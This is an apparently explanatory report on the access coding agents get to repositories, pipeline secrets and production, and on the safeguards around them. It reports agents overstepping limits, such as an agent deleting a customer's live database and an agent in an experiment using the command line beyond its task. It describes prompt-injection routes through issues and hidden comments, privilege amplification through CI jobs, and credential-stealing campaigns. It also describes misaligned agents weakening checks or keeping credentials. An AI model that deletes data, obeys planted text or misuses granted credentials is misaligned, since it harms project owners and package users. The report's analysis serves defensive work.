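# Coding agents with access to repositories, pipeline secrets and production systems

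## The path from a code change to a running system

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and changes code, and runs commands or other tools, over many steps to complete a task. Well-known examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. A developer describes a bug or a missing feature in ordinary language, and the agent finds the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. To do this, it needs access at least to the code, and often to the systems that turn code into running software. This access drew wide attention in July 2025, when an agent on Replit, a platform for building apps, deleted a customer's live database.

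### One change, from edit to installation

Suppose a small open-source library that formats dates prints the wrong weekday for 29 February. The code is in a repository, which stores a project's files and the history of every change to them. A developer copies the repository to a laptop, corrects one line and records the correction as a commit, a saved set of changes with an author's name and a short message. The commit is on a branch, a separate line of work, so the official version stays the same. According to GitHub's *Proposing changes to your work with pull requests*, a repository has one default branch and can have many others.

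The developer then uploads ("pushes") the branch and opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the change into the main code. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, colleagues comment on the changed lines, while automatic checks run the tests, try a build and scan the code for weaknesses. Once the required reviewers have approved the change and the required checks have passed, someone merges the pull request, and the corrected line becomes part of the default branch. The project's owners decide which of these steps are compulsory. If they have set no rules, anyone with write access can push straight to the default branch without a pull request.

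The merge starts the build pipeline (CI/CD, for continuous integration and continuous delivery), the automation that tests, builds, publishes and deploys code when the repository changes. GitHub's pipeline service, GitHub Actions, is the dominant one on its platform. *Missing Security-Fix Backporting for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 3 million workflows across over 49,200 public repositories. A workflow is a file of instructions for the pipeline. On GitHub it is stored in the repository with the code, so a person or program with permission to change the repository can often change the pipeline as well. A new pull request can also start a run, and so can an issue, which is a bug report or request that almost anyone may post on a public project.

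Each job in a workflow runs on a machine called a runner. The runners that GitHub hosts are mostly new virtual machines, which are simulated computers that start clean, but organisations can also supply their own machines. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) describes how a job runs. GitHub sends the runner the job and the credentials it needs, which are an automatically generated token for the repository and any secrets the project has assigned to the job. A secret is a password, key or token that gives a program access to another system. The runner downloads the project's code, fetches the ready-made components that the workflow names, many of them written by strangers, and carries out the job's steps. So for a few minutes, one machine may hold the new code, a fair amount of outside code and the key for publishing the result.

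For the date library, the last step is publication to a package registry, a public service such as npm or PyPI from which developers install other people's software. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry standard for protecting software against tampering on its way to users. SLSA's *Terminology* treats the registry as a kind of directory that matches each package name to a particular file. Publishing changes which file the name leads to. Control over that entry matters because everyone who asks for the latest version of the date library gets whatever the last authorised publisher put there.

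Suppose a hotel-booking company uses the library. Its pipeline installs the new version, builds the booking site with it and deploys the site, which means putting the new build onto the machines that serve customers. Those live systems and their data are called production. The date fix has now moved from one organisation's repository into another's production, perhaps with only two human decisions, the merge at the library and the update at the hotel company. Either organisation can automate its decision. A package can also have effects before anyone starts the finished program, because some packages contain scripts that run during installation. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* includes the case where such a script is malicious and acts before any check on the build or the running program can detect it.

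A code change does not always reach running systems quickly. Projects often keep older release branches for users who want stability, and someone has to carry each fix over to those branches. Ma and colleagues audited 474,490 such branches for security fixes to workflow files and found that 47.3% still had a weakness that the maintainers had already fixed on the default branch. When maintainers deliberately carried a fix over, the median delay was 243 days. A merged change can therefore take most of a year to be running everywhere, and a bad line that reaches a release branch may stay there after it has been removed from the main code.

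### Where a coding agent runs, and whose permissions it holds

A coding agent can do the developer's part of this work, and sometimes the rest. Its access depends heavily on where it runs, because in each place it uses someone else's permissions.

On a developer's machine, the agent runs under the developer's user account. Unless something restrains it, it can read the files the developer can read and use any logins left open, including those to cloud services. Vendors add restraints of differing strength, so agents on identical laptops may differ greatly in what they can reach, depending on their settings. In an interactive terminal session, Claude Code normally starts in what Anthropic calls auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it judges unsafe. In manual mode, the developer approves edits and most commands, but only the approval prompt protects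 files outside the working folder, and an approved command can write anywhere the user account can. The user has to turn on a sandbox to get a barrier at the operating-system level. Codex has a sandbox on by default. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it confines writing to the active workspace and gives commands no network access. OpenAI also provides an option, which it does not recommend, that removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts.

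In a vendor's cloud workspace, the agent works on a temporary machine with a copy of the repository, not on the user's laptop. Its permissions over the shared code are those the user or organisation granted when connecting the account. In Anthropic's hosted version, the user's GitHub credential never enters the machine. The session holds only a credential that works for that session and expires soon afterwards, and an intermediary server attaches the real one to each request. OpenAI removes secrets from its cloud containers before the agent starts work. GitHub limits each task to one repository, one branch at a time and exactly one pull request, according to its *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*.

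These measures protect against theft of a credential, but they do less to limit its use. With Anthropic's arrangement, GitHub applies the repository's branch rules to the access that the user connected, so if that access can bypass a rule, the agent's push can too. Microsoft's *Agent execution limits and protections* lists triggering workflows through repository events among the actions open to agents on GitHub, so permission to change code may also be permission to start the pipeline. The agent can also keep working after its developer stops. Anthropic offers a feature in which Claude watches a pull request and, when a check fails or a reviewer comments, pushes a fix if it finds a clear one.

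The agent can also run inside the pipeline, as a step in a job on a runner. There it holds the project's permissions rather than any one developer's: the job's token, the secrets that the workflow passes to it, and the rights of any app that an administrator has installed. Anthropic's standard setup for running Claude Code this way uses an app that can read and write the repository's contents and issues. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a competing design, gives the agent read-only permissions by default and routes any writing through a separate job. The choice matters because an event can start a pipeline job with no developer present. Someone with no rights over the repository may be able to start an agent that has many, by opening an issue that the agent then reads.

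Finally, some platforms build and host a whole application. A customer describes the app in a chat, and the agent writes the code, sets up the database and puts the result online, all within one company's service. The agent acts with the platform's authority over that customer's project, which may cover the code, the data and the live site. The reviewer, pipeline and deployment, which were separate in the case of the date library, can be reduced to a single conversation. Whether any check remains between the agent and production then depends on how the platform's engineers designed it. Many customers are not programmers and would have no easy way to find out.

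### How granted access can do harm

One of SLSA's design principles is to trust code rather than individuals, because individuals are "prone to mistakes, credential compromise, and sometimes malicious action." With one change, that list also fits coding agents fairly well.

An agent can make a mistake while trying to do what its operator asked, without anyone intending harm. For example, it might misunderstand the task, take the production database for a test copy, or delete files that it wrongly believes nobody uses.

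An outsider can also steer the agent. To misuse a human developer's access, an outsider might steal a password, but with an agent they may not have to steal anything. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers, including issues, comments, web pages and the documentation of other people's packages. Prompt injection is text placed where an AI system will read it, written so that the system treats it as an instruction. If it works, the agent uses its own permissions to carry out the outsider's instruction.

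The agent may also be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its operator did not give it and would not approve. It might weaken a check that keeps getting in its way, or keep a credential for later use. An observer may find this hard to distinguish from a mistake, because a missing log file looks the same in both cases. The difference still matters when designing safeguards. An agent that makes a mistake is not trying to get past the reviewer, whereas an outsider or a capable misaligned agent could choose the form and timing of a change that a reviewer is least likely to question.

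### What "without an exploit" means

An exploit uses a flaw in a system to get past a security boundary, a point where the system checks who is making a request and what they may do. In some of the past attacks that SLSA lists, intruders had to break through such a boundary. At the software company SolarWinds, they compromised the company's build platform and planted a program there that altered each build. In a much simpler attack, also listed by SLSA, a contractor who already had access to the repository of the cryptocurrency exchange SushiSwap pushed a commit that redirected cryptocurrency to the contractor. The repository's access check worked correctly, because the contractor had permission to push.

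SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* describes an insider threat, in which "an authorized individual introduces an unauthorized change." It also covers an adversary without administrator privileges who follows the project's official process for submitting changes, and one who gains control of a robot account that may submit changes without review. For the robot account, it recommends having two people review every change, including those made by robots. Strengthening the login would not help when the account's legitimate holder is the one causing the problem.

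Like other insiders, a coding agent can cause harm without an exploit, by using access that somebody deliberately granted. Every access check works correctly, but it only compares an identity with a set of permissions. It does not test whether the owner wanted this particular table deleted or this particular line published. An agent presents the same valid token whether it is confused, under a stranger's influence or pursuing its own aims.

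Prompt injection takes advantage of a weakness in how models tell instructions from other text, so it seems fair to call it an exploit. But the weakness is in the agent. The attack can succeed even if the repository, pipeline and registry have no flaws, so repairing them would not prevent it. Agents can also break boundaries, for example by escaping a sandbox, but they don't need to when the access they were granted already permits the action. An agent that can read one repository and write nowhere cannot publish a package without breaking a boundary, whatever it wants or whoever is steering it.

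In a supply-chain compromise, harmful code reaches many users through software or a supplier they already trust. An outside attacker must usually first gain control of a maintainer's account, a build machine or a publishing key. A coding agent's operator may give it equivalent access from the start. Does this access put the agent in the same position as an attacker who has already broken in, and how much of the attack would remain?

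## Write access to repositories

A coding agent needs a credential with write access to change a shared repository. On GitHub, this usually comes from a login stored on the developer's machine, a personal access token, or an app installed by an administrator. The type of credential affects what else the agent can do, such as editing the build pipeline, publishing a release or changing other repositories.

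### Where the credential comes from

Most developers log in to GitHub once on a new laptop, which then stores a key or token so that they don't have to type a password at every push. An agent on that laptop can normally use it too, without anyone granting it access. With an SSH key (a file that proves who the user is), the agent can push to every repository the developer can push to, including changes to workflow files. An SSH key doesn't work with GitHub's API, the interface through which programs open pull requests, publish releases and change settings, but a login through GitHub's command-line tool does.

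A personal access token is a password that a developer creates for a program to use. GitHub offers two types. A classic token with the general repository permission covers every repository its owner can reach, public or private. It allows changes to code, releases and collaborators, and to settings where the owner is an administrator. Editing workflow files requires one further permission. A fine-grained token can be limited to a single repository, and its owner chooses separately whether it may write to contents, pull requests, workflows or administration settings. The contents permission also lets a program merge pull requests and publish releases.

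An app has its own identity and permissions. An administrator who connects Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can choose all repositories or selected ones, according to Cursor's page *GitHub*. In the forum thread *Cursor cloud agent access to github issues*, a customer posted the app's permissions, which included read and write access to code, issues, pull requests and workflows.

Vendors combine the app's permissions with the user's in different ways. According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, its web agent gets the user's rights on the repository or the app's, whichever are narrower. Cursor likewise promises in its *Security overview* that an agent never reaches a repository its user couldn't already reach. In Anthropic's hosted version of Claude Code, a session can use any repository that the connected GitHub account can see, even if the Claude app is installed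 on only one. Anthropic advises customers who want to limit access to restrict the account on GitHub itself.

### Branch protection and who can bypass it

None of these credentials can be limited to particular branches, but branch protection can keep an agent off the default branch through rules that GitHub checks whenever someone pushes or merges. These rules can require reviews and checks, and they can forbid force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history. GitHub enforces them on its own servers, so changing the agent's settings doesn't turn them off.

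Some people and programs are exempt, however. GitHub's older branch protection rules don't apply to a repository's administrators unless its owners choose to include them. Its newer rulesets have a bypass list that can include roles, teams and apps. Administrators can also edit or delete the rules. An agent that uses an administrator's login has the same privileges, so the rules may restrict agents least on the most senior developers' laptops.

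Agents also give owners a reason to add exemptions. A ruleset that accepts commits only from certain authors blocks Copilot's cloud agent, and GitHub suggests adding Copilot to the bypass list. The list applies to the whole ruleset, so if the ruleset also requires two approvals, Copilot is exempt from that requirement too.

An agent can also satisfy a repository rule without anyone having read its code. Cursor's cloud agents sign every commit with a cryptographic key, which meets a signed-commits requirement with no extra setup, according to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*. The signature proves where the commit came from but doesn't show whether the code is good. Approvals can also come from an AI reviewer, through an option that GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) and that is off by default.

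Unprotected branches matter too, because many projects run their pipeline on every push. A push made with a job's own automatic token usually doesn't start another run, but according to Microsoft, a push made with an app token or personal access token can.

### The same agent with a narrow and a broad token

In the Cursor forum thread *Cloud Agent gh/git token missing issues:write*, a customer tested a cloud agent's token and found that it could read the repository and push a new branch but not create an issue, although the installed app had that permission. In another thread, *Cursor GH app doesn't seem to have the correct permissions*, the recommended workaround was to create a personal access token with only issue and pull request permissions, limited to the repositories needed, and put it in the agent's environment. A developer in a hurry might well create a classic token instead.

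Suppose the maintainer of the date library from the previous section does this. They also administer forty other repositories. The table compares a fine-grained token that can write only to the library's contents with a classic token that has the general repository and workflow permissions.

| Action | Narrow token | Broad token |
|---|---|---|
| Push the weekday fix to a new branch | Yes | Yes, and to the other forty repositories |
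| Push to the default branch | If no rule forbids it | If no rule forbids it, or if the maintainer can bypass the rule |
| Open an issue or pull request | No | Yes |
| Merge a pull request | If it meets the rules | If it meets the rules, or if the maintainer can bypass them |
| Publish a release | Yes | Yes, in all forty-one |
| Edit a workflow file | No | Yes |
| Change branch protection | No | Yes |
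| Invite a collaborator | No | Yes |
| Delete the repository | No | No, this takes a separate permission |

Either token is enough to fix the weekday, but the broad one would also let a mistaken or misdirected agent change forty unrelated projects and remove the rules meant to catch the change. Even with the narrow token, which gives write access to one repository, an agent can cause a new version to reach every user if publishing a release starts the job that uploads the library to a package registry. The token's narrow scope doesn't prevent this, but the project can by requiring a person to approve that job.

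### What the products allow by default

Products place their own limits on agents, in addition to those of the credential. The table compares the products' defaults as described in the vendors' 2026 documentation, including GitHub's *Application card*, Cursor's *Run Modes* and the permission guides from Anthropic and OpenAI. Copilot CLI is GitHub's agent for a developer's terminal.

| Product | Where it can push | Merging | When it asks a person |
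|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | One branch: a new one for the task, or that of an existing pull request | No | Before its changes run in the pipeline |
| Copilot CLI | Wherever the developer can, after a prompt | After a prompt | Before changing files or running potentially dangerous commands |
| Claude Code in auto mode | Any branch of the current repository, including the default | Blocked if no person has approved the pull request | After repeated blocks, or where the user has set a rule |
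| Codex on a laptop | Nowhere without approval | Only with approval | Before leaving its sandbox |
| Cursor on a laptop | Wherever the developer can, if the sandbox or a reviewing model allows it | Same | When the agent wants to go ahead despite a block, and for some protected actions |
| Cursor cloud agent | Normally its own branch, for a draft pull request | Left to a person | Never |

Copilot's cloud agent has the tightest limits on pushing. It takes instructions only from people with write access, and it can't run Git's push command itself. According to *Risks and mitigations for GitHub Copilot coding agent*, a republished GitHub guide, it also can't approve or merge a pull request, and the person who requested the work can't approve it either. These limits don't depend on the model's judgement. However, GitHub warns that the agent ignores content exclusions, the setting that hides chosen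 files from Copilot, so it can read and edit those files.

An agent that can write to only one branch can still cause harm. By default, GitHub treats its Copilot coding agent like an outside contributor, so workflows don't run on the agent's changes until someone with write access approves the run. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that removes this step, because waiting for approval slows down testing. GitHub warns that with the setting on, unreviewed code from Copilot may gain write access to the repository or access to the pipeline's secrets.

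Claude Code is much more permissive about pushing. In auto mode it can push to the default branch without asking, with some exceptions. The reviewing model judges pushes to branches with names such as "production" separately, and it blocks force pushes, attempts to disable the pipeline's checks, and workflow changes that would send a secret somewhere new. A user can lift many of these blocks by naming the exact action. A user can also tell Claude not to push, and the reviewing model will enforce that. Anthropic cautions that this instruction, unlike a written deny rule, can be lost when the software shortens a long conversation.

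Codex's sandbox makes the folder that holds Git's records read-only, so even a local commit needs approval. Cursor's laptop sandbox limits network access, but its default list of permitted sites includes github.com, so the network limit alone doesn't stop a push to GitHub.

Cursor's cloud agents normally finish by opening a draft pull request, and the company says nothing merges until a person has reviewed it. But the customer's test above suggests that the agent's token has write permission for repository contents. Such a token is not restricted to one branch, so the default branch still needs its own protection.

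### Fewer prompts, and modes with none

In 2026 vendors moved much of the work of approving actions from people to models. Cursor retired its "Ask Every Time" mode in May and made Auto-review its recommended default a week later. In Auto-review, a model judges calls that can't run in the sandbox. Anthropic began making auto mode the default in August. Codex still sends approval requests to the user by default, but it offers a similar option. OpenAI says that with this option, a separate agent grades each request to act outside the sandbox, considering the user's intent and the likely impact.

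Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change by reporting that users accepted 97% of permission prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers knew they were in a study and weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual. It is harder to dismiss the drop in the share of dangerous commands they caught, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode still let through about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

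Many developers had already stopped answering prompts. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which removes the prompts and the reviewing model but keeps a few checks, such as those on deleting a home directory. In June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of those rules covered programs such as Python, which can run almost anything, though auto mode ignores such broad rules. Rules that look narrower can also allow more than intended. Dev Leader's *The GitHub Copilot CLI Permission Model* (2026) points out that a Copilot CLI rule written to allow creating pull requests also allows merging and closing them, because the software matches only the first part of the command.

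Turning off approval prompts doesn't always remove an agent's other limits. Codex can run without asking while keeping its sandbox, so it must work within the sandbox or fail. Its full-access mode removes both the prompts and the sandbox, as does Cursor's "Run Everything". No mode changes what the credential allows or what GitHub's branch rules require. But if the laptop has a maintainer's login and the repository has no branch protection, very little stops an agent with full access from changing the official code.

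In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs measured how much a reviewing model helps against prompt injection. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time in full-access mode and 5.83% with automatic review. With Claude models, attacks succeeded an average of 0.09% of the time in bypass mode and never in auto mode. The attacks aimed at harms such as data theft and fraud, not at pushing bad code. OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. Comparing modes within each product is probably more informative than comparing the products.

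### How much code agents commit

According to *Cursor's Cloud Agents Can Now Control Their Own Computers* (2026), Cursor said in February 2026 that agents working on their own in the cloud produced more than 30% of its merged pull requests. This figure excludes work that engineers did with agents on their laptops, so the full share was probably higher. It also can't be converted directly into a share of commits, because the number of commits in a pull request varies. Cursor sells coding agents, so it is likely to use them more than most companies do.

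Researchers can count the commits in public repositories that agents label. Copilot's cloud agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who started the task as co-author, and Cursor's cloud agents sign theirs with a verified signature. An agent on a laptop can commit under the developer's name without a label, so the count is a minimum for the number of commits agents make.

Outsiders cannot see into private repositories. GitHub tells enterprise administrators how many merged pull requests Copilot's cloud agent created, so a company can measure some of its own use, but the public sees such numbers only if the company releases them. Public projects are not a reliable guide to private ones, because a volunteer project and a bank may use different agents, give them different tokens and protect their branches differently.

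## Secrets and tokens in build pipelines

Pushing a change can start a pipeline job with credentials that the person or agent who pushed it doesn't have. For example, an agent fixing a weekday bug in a date library may have no npm key, but the job that publishes the library needs one. If the agent can change what that job does, it can use the key through the job.

### How a job gets its credentials

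GitHub automatically creates a token for each job's own repository when the job starts and cancels it when the job ends. The job uses the token to download the code and, if the token has write permission, to push commits, comment on issues or create releases. The repository's owner sets the default permissions, which a workflow file can raise or lower. The file can't give the token permission to edit workflow files or change the repository's settings.

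A job usually needs stored secrets to reach other services. For example, a maintainer saves an npm key in the settings of the repository or the whole organisation. GitHub encrypts the key and doesn't display it again, but passes it to any job whose workflow file refers to it by name.

Some projects keep their most valuable secrets in an environment, GitHub's term for a named deployment target such as "production". A job gets these secrets if its workflow names the environment and the job satisfies the environment's rules. Owners can accept only jobs from certain branches, or require a named reviewer to approve each job before GitHub runs it and releases the secrets. These rules are optional, and without them any job that names the environment gets its secrets.

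A job can also get a short-lived credential from a cloud provider, so the project doesn't have to store a cloud key. The job asks GitHub for a signed statement of its repository, branch and environment, and sends this to the provider. The provider checks the signature and compares the details with a trust rule in the customer's cloud account. If they match, it issues a credential that typically expires after about an hour.

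### Which credentials write access can reach

GitHub (2026) explains that a workflow has normally run from the file in the commit that triggered it. Someone who can edit workflows can therefore push a rewritten workflow to a new branch, and the job may run before anyone else has seen the change. Protecting the default branch doesn't prevent this, because the change never has to reach that branch.

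| Credential | Can one person or agent with write access make a job use it? | When does someone else have to approve? |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic token | Yes, and a rewritten workflow can ask for write permission | Never |
| Repository or organisation secret | Yes, if the repository has access to it | Never |
| Environment secret | Yes, if the environment has no rules | If the owner requires a reviewer |
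| Short-lived cloud credential | Yes, if the trust rule accepts the agent's branch | If the trust rule accepts only an environment that requires a reviewer |

Denying an agent the separate permission to edit workflow files only partly keeps it from using pipeline credentials. Most jobs run tests and build scripts, which are ordinary files in the repository. An agent that can edit those files can run its own code with whatever credentials the workflow passes to the job.

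The approval rules have gaps too. By default, a reviewer can approve a job they started, and administrators can skip an environment's rules. An agent using such a person's login may be able to do the same.

When someone without write access opens a pull request from a fork of a public repository, the resulting job ordinarily gets a read-only token and no stored secrets. However, GitHub (2026) describes one trigger that gives the job the repository's own token and secrets.

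### Privilege amplification

*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) describes pipelines as a means of "privilege amplification". An agent may work in a tightly restricted container, but the workflows it triggers run elsewhere, often with production credentials, network access and permission to deploy. The agent can write a script in the container and have the pipeline run it with those wider rights. It can also read the job's logs, which may contain tokens.

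Goel models an agent as four parts: a language model, its tools, the environment in which it runs, and its permissions. Risk arises when the permissions exceed what the task requires and the tools let the agent use the excess permissions in other systems. For an agent with access to a pipeline, a list of only the permissions inside its container would be incomplete. A fuller list would add the permissions of every job that the agent can start or change.

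Suppose the date library's agent works in a sandbox with no network access and no secrets. It adds a line to the tests' setup file, which is harmless in the sandbox because there is nothing to steal. After the push, a runner with internet access and the npm key executes the same line. Removing secrets from the agent's workspace, as OpenAI does in its cloud containers, doesn't affect this route. GitHub's default does, because a person must approve workflows before they run on Copilot's changes. Turning off that step saves time but removes a safeguard against this route.

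In a small experiment, Goel tested an agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 that could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. The agent attempted four scenarios ten times each without defences. It behaved unsafely in all ten runs of the scenario in which pipeline scripts sent secrets to an outside address, and in all ten runs of the scenario in which secrets were available in its own environment. In the other two scenarios, it followed instructions planted in repository files in nine of ten runs, and used the command line in four of ten runs when it needed only to read and write files. Goel reports that simple defences, such as checking pipeline scripts against a policy, substantially reduced the unsafe outcomes.

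These percentages are weak evidence of how often commercial coding agents leak secrets, because Goel used one bare agent, designed the scenarios to expose particular weaknesses and counted any action beyond the task as unsafe. But the pipeline result shows that secrets can leak by this route when every component functions as designed. Goel assumes an agent that means well but makes mistakes. A misaligned agent would have the same route and could look for it deliberately.

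### The hijacked accounts of autumn 2026

Human attackers used this route on a large scale in November 2026. They had stolen credentials for 4,837 GitHub accounts, and on 10 November they began testing which repositories those accounts could write to. The security company Aikido named the campaign wfx-loot, after labels in the attackers' code. According to StepSecurity's *WFX Phantom*, the attackers used valid tokens to open pull requests and push commits, as a developer would, and did not exploit any bug in GitHub Actions.

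The attacker first opened a harmless pull request in each repository to confirm that the token worked. In some repositories, the attacker then made a second change, adding a script that collected the pipeline's secrets and cloud credentials. The attacker usually reversed this change within minutes and deleted the job's logs, often along with the record of the run. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) notes that the only remaining trace was often a skipped number in the list of runs.

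Aikido counted test pull requests in 61,764 repositories. StepSecurity found more than 63,000 on the morning of 12 November, but Aikido's search had ended the day before and new ones were still appearing every few minutes. The Hacker News' *Attacker Used 4,837 Hijacked GitHub Accounts to Run a CI Secret Stealer* (2026) reports that the stealing job ran in at least 1,806 repositories. A day later, TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* and Bailey's *wfx-loot* (2026) gave at least 1,835. All three attribute their figure to Aikido, so the company probably updated its count.

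The job ran in 1,835 of 61,764 repositories, or 3.0%, using the later figure, and in 2.9% using the earlier one. Each stolen account led to about 13 repositories on average, and the attacker got the job to run in one repository for every 2.6 accounts.

The 3% is a poor measure of how often a planted job succeeded, because the attacker never planted one in most of the repositories tested. SafeDep, another security company, found malicious commits in 8,093 repositories. If that were the full number, the job would have run in about 23% of them. The true share could well be lower, because SafeDep searched only the default branches of public repositories and so missed some planted jobs. Aikido's count is also a minimum and covers only public repositories.

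The Hacker News reports that in most of the other repositories, either the attacker pushed nothing after the test pull request, or the repository's settings or the account's permissions stopped the job. So the other repositories were not all well defended, and some may have had no pipeline or nothing worth stealing. The owners don't seem to have noticed and stopped the attack, because about nine in ten of the test pull requests were still open days later.

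Of the test pull requests, 10,431 went to repositories that the account didn't own but could reach as a collaborator or through an organisation. Bailey reports that the stolen accounts included bots allowed to bypass branch protection. GitHub suggests this kind of exemption when a rule blocks Copilot. According to Zorz, the attacker's script could also forge the passing checks that some branch rules require.

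StepSecurity traced 173 of the test pull requests to tokens that GitHub had issued to an app from Fly.io, a hosting company, so the app could act for its users. StepSecurity found no evidence of a breach at Fly.io. The app could write to code, pull requests and pipeline runs, which was enough for every step of the attack. An app for a coding agent may well have similar permissions, and the one that Cursor's customer examined could also edit workflow files.

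The campaign also reached package registries, apparently by accident. Zorz reports that automatic publishing carried the malicious code into one PHP package and two versions of a Go module. In the Go module, the code was only in a workflow file, which Go builds never run. At least 50 of the hijacked accounts belonged to people who publish packages, but Aikido believes the attacker mainly wanted pipeline secrets.

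A separate campaign, GhostAction, had used the same approach a month earlier. According to The Hacker News' *Credential-Stealing GitHub Actions Workflows Planted in Tens of Thousands of Repositories* (2026), more than 500 accounts committed a malicious workflow to tens of thousands of repositories from 7 October. The attacker used one maintainer's account to push it to 318 repositories in 16 minutes. Poireault (2026), in *New Supply Chain Attack Compromises Tens of Thousands of GitHub Repos*, reports that the job had run in affected repositories, but that researchers had seen no resulting malicious packages on PyPI or Rust's registry.

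Zorz reports that the November campaign hit GhostAction's earlier victims more often than other accounts. The attacker put the new script inside GhostAction's workflow files in over 100 repositories. Aikido nevertheless thinks different people were probably responsible, so adding the two campaigns' figures together would be wrong.

Both campaigns show how much an attacker can gain from write access alone. A coding agent with a broad token has the same kind of access, though usually to the repositories of one developer or organisation rather than those of thousands of strangers.

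### Safeguards and what they leave open

Suppose the date library has one workflow, which runs on every push. It tests the code, publishes new versions to npm and uploads the documentation to a cloud account. The agent can write to the library's code and workflows but can't change its settings. The table shows what the job can use as the maintainer adds safeguards one at a time, keeping the earlier ones in place.

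| Safeguard added | Credentials of the job as the maintainer wrote it | Credentials if the agent rewrites the job on its own branch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Token that can read and write; npm key; permanent cloud key | The same |
| Minimal token permissions | Read-only token; both keys | Token that can read and write; both keys |
| Protected environment for both keys | Read-only token; both keys only on the default branch and after approval | Token that can read and write; neither key |
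| Pinned outside components | No change, but only fixed versions of outside code can use them | No change, and the agent can choose other outside code |
| Short-lived credentials in place of both keys | Read-only token; npm and cloud credentials that expire soon, only on the default branch and after approval | Token that can read and write; no npm or cloud credential |

The protected environment makes the largest difference. Once it is in place, rewriting the job on a branch gives the agent little beyond the write access it already had. But if the agent has the broad token from the previous section, which lets its holder change settings, it could remove the approval requirement.

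Minimal token permissions help mainly when the agent or an outside component misuses the job without rewriting its workflow. They don't restrict access to stored secrets. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) describes a campaign that planted more than 13,500 branches from over 850 hijacked accounts. The campaign's workflow gave the automatic token no permissions, because the attacker wanted only the stored secrets, which the job could still read.

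The Gheist attackers also requested the secrets of every environment in a repository, which are often production credentials. An environment therefore protects its secrets only if it has rules about which jobs can use them. If the rule requires human approval, the reviewer has to recognise a bad job, and Goel warns that people who approve many requests grow careless. A harmful line of code from an agent could also be merged into the default branch through an ordinary pull request, then run with access to the npm key when a reviewer approves the next routine release.

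A workflow usually refers to an outside component by a version label, and whoever controls the component can move that label to different code. In March 2026, according to Fares and colleagues, an attacker did this with a component from the security company Xygeni and gained control of runners that used the label. The compromise of the tj-actions component a year earlier affected far more projects. Pinning a component to an exact commit means that new code from its owner has no effect until someone updates the reference. But the component may download further code while it runs, and an agent that can edit the workflow can change the reference. Automatic scanners can help find unpinned components and excessive permissions, but Fares and colleagues found that none of the nine they compared covered all ten common types of weakness.

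Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use what a job leaks, but not what the job does before they expire. In the November campaign, the script used the cloud access it found to create permanent AWS keys. It also changed a trust rule so that any AWS account could use a role, and added a way for the compromised repository's workflows to sign in to Azure. Zorz points out that the changes to the trust rules still work after the owner replaces every secret. To prevent this, owners also have to block the job's cloud role from creating keys or editing trust rules.

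GitHub has added an allow list, in public preview since June 2026, that lets administrators choose who can trigger workflows and with which events. It wouldn't distinguish an agent from the developer whose account it uses. GitHub is also testing a network firewall for runners, which so far records outgoing connections but doesn't block them. Such a record would have been little use against Gheist, because its job wrote the secrets into the job's own log for the attackers to download through GitHub.

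GitHub's approval hold has had more effect. Since 28 July, GitHub has paused public-repository workflow runs that it identifies as potentially malicious (GitHub, 2026). A collaborator with write access has to approve them in a logged-in web session, so a stolen token isn't enough. Every public Gheist run that McCarthy and Ramati checked was still waiting for approval. Yet the wfx-loot job ran in at least 1,806 public repositories in November, possibly because the attacker usually added the script to an existing workflow, whereas Gheist created a new one. A coding agent's harmful change might be even harder to identify if it looked like ordinary development work.

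The hold doesn't cover private repositories, where companies keep much of their production code. McCarthy and Ramati found that Gheist's jobs ran to completion in those repositories. Hours later, someone used cloud credentials from the same organisations to list the contents of their AWS secret stores.

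## Outsiders steering pipeline agents through issues and pull requests

If a project runs an agent in its pipeline to sort issues or review pull requests, a stranger with a free GitHub account may be able to reach credentials just by writing something the agent will read. The attackers of autumn 2026 needed stolen accounts with write access to reach the same kinds of credentials.

### How a stranger's text becomes an instruction

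Suppose the date library's maintainer adds a workflow that starts an agent to sort bug reports whenever someone opens an issue. The workflow combines the maintainer's instructions, such as "choose a label for this report", with the issue's title and body, and sends them to a language model as a single prompt. This makes prompt injection possible, because the model may follow a sentence in the issue as if the maintainer had written it.

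Older injection attacks on pipelines required text that a program would run as code, but a plausible request in plain English may be enough to steer an agent. The pipeline job provides the access the attacker needs, typically a repository token, a paid API key for the model, and tools for running commands or editing files.

Microsoft (2026) recommends a "Rule of Two" for such workflows. A workflow may do any two of the following, but should never do all three: read untrusted text, access secrets, or change things and send data out. An agent for sorting issues easily ends up doing all three, because it has to read strangers' reports, needs the model key, and is of little use if it can't comment or set labels. A comment on a public issue can also send data out.

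People may not see the instruction. In public repositories, Microsoft found issues that contained instructions in a kind of comment that GitHub doesn't display but that the model receives in the raw text. In another case, someone filed what looked like a feature request on a copy of a large documentation project. The agent added code that would have stolen visitors' login sessions to a page, and proposed the change in a pull request. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy for practice. A maintainer would still have had to merge the change, but the person who filed the request didn't need write access to get the agent to write it.

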